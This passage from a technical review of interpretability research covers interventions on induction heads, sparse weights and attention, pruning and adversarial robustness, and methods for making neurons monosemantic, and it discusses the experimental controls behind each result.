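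They then calculated the score on the training text itself, wherever a pair of tokens recurred. This time the score fell on both natural and random text, but the model could still continue a repeated random sequence. The attention patterns showed how. Suppose the sequence A B C D is later followed by A B. An ordinary induction head attends from the second B to C, which the penalty discourages. The penalised model attended to D, the next position, instead. An earlier layer can record at D that C came just before it, so attending to D can still give the model the information it needs to predict C. The score counts only attention to C, so attending to D adds nothing to the loss.

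The penalty changed the prefix-matching score without removing the copying ability it was supposed to indicate. The copying test revealed this, which measuring prefix matching again would not have done. BERT could similarly satisfy the penalty on syntactic attention and still get information about a word's grammatical neighbour, because that information may also be available at other positions. BERT's grammar did get worse, so if it used those positions, they did not fully make up for the lost attention. The same doubt applies to the copying penalty in the reading-time study, unless the models also copied less.

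Resetting the heads also failed. In a model with 160 million parameters, Şahin and colleagues replaced a head's weights with random ones whenever its score passed 0.3. The model ended with about three times as many high-scoring heads as an ordinary one. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and scores rose in every head. Copying still helped the model predict repeated text in the training data, so training kept rebuilding the heads.

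### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues therefore changed the training loss. Their method, Hapax, keeps every token in the input but leaves a token out of the loss if the same token followed the same predecessor earlier in the context. In "Ada Lovelace met Ada Lovelace", the second "Lovelace" doesn't count towards the loss, but the second "Ada" does because "met" hasn't appeared before.

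They trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. The rule left 31.7% of the tokens out of the Hapax loss. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy in continuing a repeated string of 25 random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and it developed gradually. In the ordinary model, 12 heads reached a score above 0.8.

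Losing almost a third of the training signal might have weakened copying by itself. As a control, the researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of positions left out of the loss, but chosen at random. This model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The drop in copying therefore depended on which positions they left out.

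Hapax reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Its copying accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at 5,000 steps but only 66% below at 19,900, so the model recovered some copying even though its loss never rewarded it.

Part of the remaining prefix matching may come from later heads whose random starting weights already respond to the output of previous-token heads. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that eventually scored highest in the Hapax model also responded to the inserted output. A model may learn previous-token heads even when copying brings no reward, because they have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

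### Tasks that need new answers

To test in-context learning, Şahin and colleagues gave each model five worked examples of a task followed by a new case. The Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model on nearly all the tasks where the answer is already in the prompt. For instance, it correctly picked the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. More informative were 34 tasks where the answer is generally not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. On these, Hapax averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%.

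Some of the 34 tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the right one, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and Hapax rose to 22.1%. Hapax then did significantly better than the ordinary model on 26 tasks and significantly worse on 2.

That comparison probably exaggerates Hapax's advantage. When a token recurs, the Hapax loss includes the next token only if it differs from every token that followed the earlier occurrences. The method therefore trains the model not to copy, as well as removing the reward for copying. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

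Avoiding earlier answers helps when the examples never contain the right one. In sentiment classification, if the right answer is "negative", all five examples must be labelled "positive", so a model that repeats their label will be wrong. The ordinary model scored 2.7% on this test and Hapax 36.8%. When the examples could include the right answer, the ordinary model did better, scoring 64.6% to Hapax's 17.4%.

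Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because restricting the examples hardly changes the scores. On these tasks, the Hapax model beat the ordinary model by 78% to 55% on past tenses, 77% to 64% on plurals and 42% to 30% on capital cities. Even these gains may not come from weaker copying. The Hapax model may instead have done better because its training concentrated on producing new tokens. Its loss includes only positions that simple copying can't predict, which make up about 68% of the positions in the ordinary loss.

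The results still refute the claim that a model of this kind must suddenly develop many strong induction heads before it can learn such tasks. When the examples excluded the right answer, both models began to improve at about the same time. Two further pairs of runs, with different seeds and hardware, showed the same pattern. With 2.8 billion parameters, Hapax scored higher, 25.2% to 23.0%, even with unrestricted examples. But the results can't show that the tasks need no induction heads, because the main Hapax model kept one strong head and about a third of the copying accuracy.

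A stricter version of Hapax also treated similar tokens as repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This left 52.5% of tokens out of the loss and reduced copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples excluded the answer. New-answer tasks may depend on some of the copying that the milder version left in place, or the stricter version may have excluded too much useful training signal. But accuracy on word translation rose from 4.3% to 7.9%, so at least that task doesn't seem to need much copying.

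### The cost in prediction and the problem with the original measure

Training with Hapax made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the randomly masked one. The 1.09 gap means that the Hapax model typically gave the correct token only about a third of the probability that the ordinary model did. The higher loss came from repeated tokens, since the Hapax model had a lower loss than the ordinary model on tokens that copying couldn't predict. The text it generated was also less repetitive, and a language model judge rated it more fluent.

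Hapax had almost no in-context learning by Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. In the runs with additional seeds, this difference stayed near zero at first and then became negative, yet these models learned to do new-answer tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The original hypothesis may therefore be right about Olsson and colleagues' measure, which largely reflects copying, but wrong about in-context learning more broadly.

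Other heads, called function-vector heads, may contribute more to new-answer tasks. They carry information about the task, such as "give the capital", from the examples to the position where the model answers. They still developed under Hapax, and ablating them hurt performance on these tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

### Adding text to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads instead. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short artificial snippets into the training text. A forward snippet is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, so a model can predict the second half only by copying. A backward snippet repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a balanced version of the training uses both kinds. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural example fell steadily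 from 50% to zero, an average of one snippet for every four examples. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds and the same amount of compute for every version of a given size.

At the two smaller sizes, Bi-Induct models developed induction heads two or three layers closer to the input than ordinary models, and had slightly more of them. Average accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size. Sabry and Belz also tested the models on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking one from a list. The balanced version did slightly better than the ordinary model at 0.5 billion parameters (10.4% against 9.6%), but at 1 billion the ordinary model clearly outperformed all three versions.

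The table shows the results at 1 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The last two columns show the relative change in task accuracy after ablating one head in each layer, either the strongest induction head or a random head.

| Training | Accuracy on 19 tasks | Perplexity | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.0% | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
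| Forward snippets | 15.2% | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Backward snippets | 14.7% | 14.9 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Balanced | 14.9% | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Ablating induction heads did the most relative damage to the ordinary model at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can amplify a mechanism without making the model depend on it. They suggest that the snippets produced several heads that could replace one another, which fits the redundancy found in other ablation studies. The relative changes are noisy, though. In the smallest ordinary models, whose accuracy started at only 5.3%, ablating random heads produced a relative increase of 17%.

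It isn't clear that Bi-Induct increased induction at 1 billion parameters, although Sabry and Belz describe the increase as reliable, so the poor result at that size is not good evidence that more induction is useless or harmful. They counted 12 leading heads with a positive induction score in the ordinary model and only six in the forward-snippet model. The ordinary model also formed its first strong heads closer to the input, and those heads scored higher. By these measures, the model with more induction did better, which would be consistent with a benefit from induction.

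The snippets also replaced some natural text, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge. No version of the training produced meaningful backward copying, yet backward snippets lowered accuracy about as much as forward ones. The drop in accuracy may therefore have come from something common to all the snippets, such as replacing natural text. Training with snippets of random tokens without repetition would test this more directly.

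The ablation figures also suggest that the strongest induction heads were not the only reason for the ordinary model's lead. After ablation, the ordinary model's accuracy was about 16.1%, higher than the intact forward-snippet model's 15.2%. Ablating the strongest heads in both models shrank the gap from 4.8 percentage points to about 3.1.

### Building copying into the architecture

An ordinary language model has one output layer, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copy head beside it. The copy head spreads its probability over earlier positions in the text, then adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token. The model combines the two predictions for each token v:

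$$p(v) = (1-g)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + g\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model computes g, the share given to copying, separately at each position. Training uses only the ordinary loss, with no extra reward for copying.

They compared ordinary and copy-paste models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences that repeat once. The ordinary model with full attention got worse as the repeats moved further apart. When the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long, its loss on the second half was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 from guessing every token with equal probability. The copy-paste model predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. Yet on sequences of 128 tokens it had only four induction heads (those scoring above 0.3), while ordinary models had 13 to 15.

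These models still use induction to copy, but the new architecture has moved much of the mechanism into the copy head. To continue a sequence in which A was followed by B, the copy head has to point from the second A to the earlier B, which is the same pattern that defines an induction head. The count of induction heads leaves out the copy head because it includes only attention heads in the rest of the network.

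Copy-paste models also predicted ordinary text better. In 135-million-parameter models with full attention, the copy head lowered perplexity from 16.33 to 15.83 across three seeds, a drop at least 15 times the variation between seeds. But predictions improved even for tokens that the model was very unlikely to copy, so better copying can't fully explain the improvement.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to a better training signal. In the 135-million-parameter model, the output layer passes a signal about 49,152 possible tokens back through only 576 numbers, which loses over 99% of the signal's size. The copy head gives the signal a second, less restricted route. When they stopped the copy head from sending training signals to the rest of the network, about three quarters of the gain disappeared. But this model also copied less, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the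 effect of the training signal from that of copying.

A second experiment helps with that problem by using models trained to predict single bytes instead of tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the output layer no longer restricts the signal. In these models, the copy head brought no gain, although copying still made up about as large a share of the predictions as before. Much of the improvement with ordinary tokens therefore seems to be a side effect of the architecture.

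### What disagreement between methods reveals

Training with the attention penalty lowered the prefix-matching score but left copying almost intact, whereas training with Hapax lowered the score and made copying much worse. In copy-paste models, having fewer induction heads was associated with better copying. The effect of the number or strength of these heads on copying therefore depends on whether the training method leaves or creates another way to copy. A researcher who had tried only one of these methods could have concluded that induction heads are irrelevant to copying, essential for it or an obstacle to it, depending on the method.

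Agreement between methods is more persuasive when their side effects differ, because no single side effect can explain all the results. There isn't yet enough evidence to say that the methods agree on whether new-answer tasks depend on induction heads. Hapax reduced both the heads and the copying, and most of the ability to do these tasks survived. Bi-Induct adds little evidence because it may not have increased induction at the model size where results clearly differed, and more than half of its 19 simpler tasks involve picking a word from a list in the prompt.

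Copy-paste models could provide a more useful comparison, because their copy head lets them copy well with few induction heads in the rest of the network. If they did worse than ordinary models on the 34 new-answer tasks, induction heads might contribute something besides copying. If they did equally well, researchers could switch off the copy head to see whether the models relied on it for these tasks instead of on induction heads.

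## Sparse weights and sparse activations

A network is sparse if most of its weights, activations or attention links are zero. It could carry out almost any computation sparsely or densely, so sparsity isn't tied to any one task. Researchers who change induction heads can check the effect on copying, but those who train sparser networks have mostly asked whether the networks become easier for people to explain, and sometimes whether they become more robust.

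### Three kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. It is the same for every input because the weights don't change after training. Activation sparsity is the share of units that output zero on a given input, averaged over many inputs. Different inputs can activate different units. Attention sparsity is the share of possible links between tokens that carry exactly zero attention.

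A small model can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose an attention step averages the tokens it reads, and four units then process the result. Every token consists of the same four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so the average does too. Each unit has one of the four as its "own" number and outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative. The table counts only the weights of these units.

| Weights of each unit | Tokens read | Non-zero weights | Outputs | Sparse in |
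|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on its own number, 0 on the rest | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | Weights |
| 1 on its own number, −1 on the rest | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | Activations |
| 1 on every number | 1 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | Attention |

Sparse weights can spread attention across more tokens. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into shares of attention. If all the weights used to compute the scores are zero, the scores are equal and the head attends equally to every token.

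The usual way to encourage sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights (or activations) to the loss. Suppose the task alone would set a weight to a, and moving it to w costs ½(w − a)². For positive a, the best value with the penalty is

$$w = \max(a - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With λ = 0.3, a weight of 0.2 becomes zero and a weight of 1 becomes 0.7, so the penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove.

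Keeping only the top k values avoids this shrinkage because it sets the rest to zero and leaves those k unchanged. Applying this rule to activations leaves different units active for each input. A cap on non-zero weights applies the same rule to the weights during training, which leaves one fixed set of connections for all inputs.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used such a cap to train small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the cap gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the top quarter of activations, so the intervention changed both weight sparsity and activation sparsity.

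They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task and the connections between them. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches for the model's nodes, which are single neurons and single channels that carry information between layers, to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. They held each switched-off node at its average activation. The final circuit was the smallest that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

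The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablation confirmed that the sparse models relied on their circuits. Performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, but not when they removed everything else. They removed nodes by setting them to their average values, which they acknowledge is a lenient test. In early trials, circuits had much more difficulty passing a stricter test, in which the removed nodes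 take values from other, randomly chosen inputs.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from how Gao and colleagues measured circuit size. They counted connections, which are non-zero weights, and the cap directly limits the number of non-zero weights. If ten neurons can each read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 connections between the neurons and the channels, while a sparse model might have ten, even if the neurons are equally hard to describe. The researchers also explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, but they chose circuits that looked simple.

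*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on circuit size. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, and that this is not true of dense models. The comparison included a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories.

### The cost of sparse weights

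When Gao and colleagues kept a model's total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they instead kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and widened the model, its circuits became smaller and it predicted code better. Larger models therefore offer a better trade-off, but the researchers had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

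Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

If a sparse model has to be wider than a dense one to reach the same loss, its circuits may be smaller partly because the extra width leaves more room for each concept to have its own neuron. Comparing it with a dense model of the same width would help separate the effects of width and sparsity, although the dense model would probably predict code better.

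### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models instead. Softmax never gives a link exactly zero attention, so an ordinary penalty would leave many weak links that still carry information. They added a gate to every link, which is open (1) or closed (0) at random, with a probability that depends on the two tokens. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then minimised

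$$\sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(CE - \tau)$$

where E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l, CE is the loss for predicting the next token, and τ is the highest loss they were willing to accept. Here λ multiplies the prediction error instead of the sparsity term, and it adjusts itself during training. It rises when the loss is above τ and falls when the loss is below, which lets training close more gates.

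GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to the target of 3.50. OLMo-7B ended up using 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. A transformer can therefore predict text about this well without most of its attention links, at least on short passages (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo). These results don't show whether sparser attention improves prediction, because the researchers set the target loss in advance.

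When the models had to continue a repeated string of letters, nine attention heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits were simpler, with 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of heads is the better manipulation check because the training penalised links directly but not heads.

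### Condensing one behaviour

Both methods make the whole model sparse, but Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tried to concentrate a single behaviour in fewer connections. The method treats the model as a graph in which components such as attention heads send information to later ones. It ranks the connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour and cuts the weakest 30%. A cut connection carries the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer, so it no longer helps the model find the correct answer. The method then trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) to reproduce the original model's output probabilities through the remaining connections. If accuracy falls too far or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

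Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

In one control, running the same search without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so the reduction came from changing the weights and not from a better search. In another, training the adapter without cutting any connections left the behaviour as widely spread as before. Condensing one behaviour did not make the other three easier to locate, which suggests that the method doesn't simplify the model in general. The method also made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text by a median of 9%.

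### Explaining the sparse model or the ordinary one

All three methods change a network to make it easier to explain. Their results support the claim that training for sparsity simplifies explanations, but they don't show that ordinary networks rely on sparse mechanisms. The 52 extra heads in the original GPT-2's copying circuit may have done work that training moved elsewhere in the network.

Circuit Condensation illustrates the difference on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 with distinct roles in this task. Only 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 heads were among those 26, and the circuit left out three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar therefore describes it as a sufficient part of the known mechanism. Someone who studied only the condensed model would underestimate the original's redundancy.

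Some evidence suggests that the explanations carry over to the original models. Nearly all connections in the condensed circuits appeared in the larger circuits found in the original models. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, condensed circuits also predicted which questions the original model would get wrong better than circuits of the same size taken directly from it.

Gao and colleagues studied a sparse model that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.10 from one bracket in ten tokens. They therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as if they weren't nested, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method, but they could also fail on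 long lists for other reasons.

They also intervened on a dense model, using a sparse model trained alongside it and linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. Its output therefore depends on a direction in its activations that the sparse model helped to find. But this doesn't show that the dense model closes strings with a circuit as small as the sparse model's.

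### Pruning and adversarial attacks

Researchers have also tested whether sparsity makes networks more robust, regardless of whether it makes them easier to understand. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the smallest third of a classifier's remaining weights and retrained it. The networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks as they became sparser, but only up to a point. Beyond that, their resistance fell, sometimes before their accuracy on clean images did.

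They found the same rise and fall when they put an L1 penalty on activations in two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows what share of the units feeding the last layer were silent, and the accuracy with and without a simple attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount.

| Network | Silent units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% |
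| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 98% | 99.19% | 77.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so it can't explain the differences in robustness. But an L1 penalty makes activations sparser and also shrinks the ones that remain, and either change could have affected the attack. The rise and fall is as ambiguous as the one the selectivity penalty produced in ResNet18.

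The effect of sparse weights on robustness also depends on the attack. A version of LeNet-300-100 with 98% of its weights removed had 38% accuracy under the pixel-shifting attack, compared with 27% for the dense original. But an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error succeeded with a smaller change on the sparse network (1.11) than on the dense one (1.39).

### Transformers with lazy neurons

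Transformers develop sparse activations without any sparsity penalty. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that on average 3.0% of units were active in the language model T5-Base and 6.3% in the image classifier ViT-B/16, compared with about half before training. In every layer of the image classifier, fewer than 10% of units were active even after training on random labels, so this sparsity does not show that the network has found meaningful structure in the data.

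To test whether more sparsity helps, they trained a version of the image classifier that kept only the 128 most active of the 3,072 units in each of these layers. Both versions had the same number of weights and almost the same accuracy on clean images.

| Outcome | Ordinary | Top 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
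| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |

This is better evidence for a benefit than the L1 experiment, since keeping the top k doesn't directly shrink the activations that remain. But the finished network is not much sparser than an ordinary one, because the cap allows 4.2% of units to be active and ordinary training already leaves about 6%. The difference is much larger at the start of training, when about 1,500 units per layer would be active without the cap. The gain could therefore come from limiting the network early on, as with weight decay, rather than from the sparsity of the final network. Applying the cap only during the first or the second half of training would help distinguish these explanations.

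The noise results also show that sparsity has no single effect on robustness to corruption. Class selectivity can be seen as sparsity in the class information that units carry. Penalising it made that information less sparse, yet this too improved robustness to corrupted images.

### Capacity, width and weight size

Removing weights also reduces a network's capacity, the range of functions it can learn. Lower capacity can stop a network from memorising noise, but it can also leave the network unable to learn the task. The LeNet and top-128 comparisons match networks on clean accuracy, so a difference in robustness doesn't simply reflect a difference in ordinary performance. The networks may still differ in capacity, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons.

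Researchers can control for capacity by comparing networks with the same number of non-zero weights. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2022) made networks wider and deeper as they made them sparser. Up to a certain sparsity, these networks matched and often outperformed their dense versions on corrupted images and adversarial attacks. At very high sparsity, accuracy and robustness fell together, which Timpl and colleagues attribute to loose connections between layers. They conclude that the rapid loss of robustness in earlier pruning studies came from lower capacity rather than sparsity itself.

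Equal parameter counts introduce a new difference, though. A layer with n inputs, n outputs and a share d of non-zero weights has

$$N = d\,n^2$$

non-zero weights. To halve d while keeping N fixed, a researcher has to make the layer about 1.4 times wider. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) used sparsity in this way to study width, and found that, up to a point, wide sparse networks improved as much as wide dense ones with many more weights. The gains that Timpl and colleagues found may therefore come from width. A fixed-width comparison leaves capacity uncontrolled, and a fixed-count comparison leaves width uncontrolled, so a convincing study would report both.

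Sparse networks can also be more robust to corruption without extra width. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) found that methods that add and remove connections throughout training consistently outperformed dense training on corrupted images and videos when 10% to 50% of the weights were zero, without using more compute. But moving the connections may itself have helped, for example by letting the network explore more solutions.

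Experiments on sparsity need a separate control for weight size, because smaller weights generally make a network's output less sensitive to changes in the input, which can improve robustness independently of sparsity. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, controlled for weight size while concentrating a network's weights in fewer units. In fully connected networks, they rescaled each layer after every step to keep the sum of its squared weights constant. In a ResNet18, they used a penalty that depends only on the relative sizes of the units' weights. In both, robustness to attack fell as the weights became more concentrated, and the same happened in networks trained to resist attacks.

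For example, suppose a layer has four inputs and four units, and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. The squared weights add up to 4, and an attacker who can change each input by e can move any one unit by at most 2e. If one unit instead has four weights of 1 and all the other weights in the layer are zero, the squared weights still add up to 4, but the attacker can move that unit by 4e.

Barsbey and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty on whole units has two competing effects. It shrinks the weights, which makes the network harder to fool, but it also concentrates them, which makes the network easier to fool. When the penalty is strong, the harm from concentration outweighs the benefit of smaller weights. To separate the two effects, they also looked for single alterations that fool a network on many images. Concentrating the weights made networks more vulnerable to these alterations, while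 making all the weights larger made them more vulnerable only to attacks tailored to each image.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 results, because Guo and colleagues removed individual weights throughout each layer instead of concentrating them in a few units. Two networks can have the same share of zero weights but have the others arranged differently, so overall sparsity may not determine robustness. To test this, researchers could train networks with the same width, number of non-zero weights and total weight size, and vary only how evenly the non-zero weights are spread among the units.

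## One meaning per neuron

Sparse networks are easier to explain partly because each neuron takes part in fewer computations. But a neuron with few connections can still respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single recognisable feature is called monosemantic. Some researchers have reported better performance after training networks to have more monosemantic neurons, and others after training them to have fewer.

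### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might store three features if feature A activates neuron 1, feature B activates neuron 2, and feature C activates both.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
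| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can detect A when neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2, B when neuron 2 is more active, and C when both are active. This fails only when A and B occur together, because they then produce the same pattern as C. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, A and B occur together in 0.01% of inputs. A layer that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would be wrong on 1% of inputs. Sharing neurons therefore works well when features are rare, but it makes both neurons polysemantic.

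Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, A and B, but one outputs (A − B)/√2 and the other (A + B)/√2. Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This mixing is a rotation, so it changes what each neuron means but keeps the distances and angles between the activations for different inputs the same.

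Monosemanticity also differs from class selectivity. A neuron that detects curved edges is monosemantic, but wheels, faces and bowls all have curved edges, so its selectivity index may be close to zero. A polysemantic neuron can also have a high selectivity index. If a neuron averages 0.5 on cats, 0.5 on cars and zero on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, its mean over the classes other than cats is 0.5/9, or 0.056, which gives a selectivity of 0.8. The selectivity experiments therefore don't show whether monosemantic neurons help a network.

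### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Each neuron multiplies its value by its softmax share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. Values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature that uses a single neuron, with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0, passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, with values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, shrinks to a quarter of its size. This difference pushes training toward giving each feature its own neuron.

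Neurons in language models with SoLU seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. After Elhage and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread, models with 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

To judge a neuron, a researcher spent a minute or two reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models,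 so competition between neurons may not explain the whole gain.

The normalization may also let polysemantic features through in a hidden form. It divides by the spread of the activations, so shrinking all of them tenfold doesn't change its output. When no strong feature is present, it can therefore restore a feature that SoLU has made faint. One of the researchers sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that the neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after normalization than before. The sorting was not blind.

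Elhage and colleagues judged neurons by their strongest activations before normalization, but later layers receive the activations after normalization, which weakens the manipulation check. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several otherwise.

They regarded the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that superposition helps language models. But they had added the normalization to correct the scale of activations and make training easier, and those effects could also explain some of the recovery. Barez and colleagues suggest that constraining one layer may not remove the incentive to compress features, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does.

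### Toy networks with known features

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) created 512 artificial features, so they didn't have to judge neurons by eye. Each feature was present in one example in 64. They compressed every example into 64 numbers and trained small networks to recover the features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to all the features.

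Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. These neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, so a negative one acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.3, interference of 0.2 from other features doesn't activate a neuron, but a signal of 1 does.

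Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to design an intervention. They started training with biases of about −1, so low that no neuron was active. Weight decay on the biases alone then slowly raised them until neurons began to respond. The researchers switched off this decay for the second half of training, so the networks finished training on the ordinary loss. The method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

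The effect of monosemanticity on performance depended on the number of neurons. Networks with 16 to 128 neurons performed equally well with and without the intervention. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more neurons than features they did slightly better. On this task, networks with enough neurons can perform well without most of them being polysemantic. But even the highly monosemantic networks still had about 65 polysemantic neurons, and real language models probably have far more features than neurons.

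### Monosemantic features and noise

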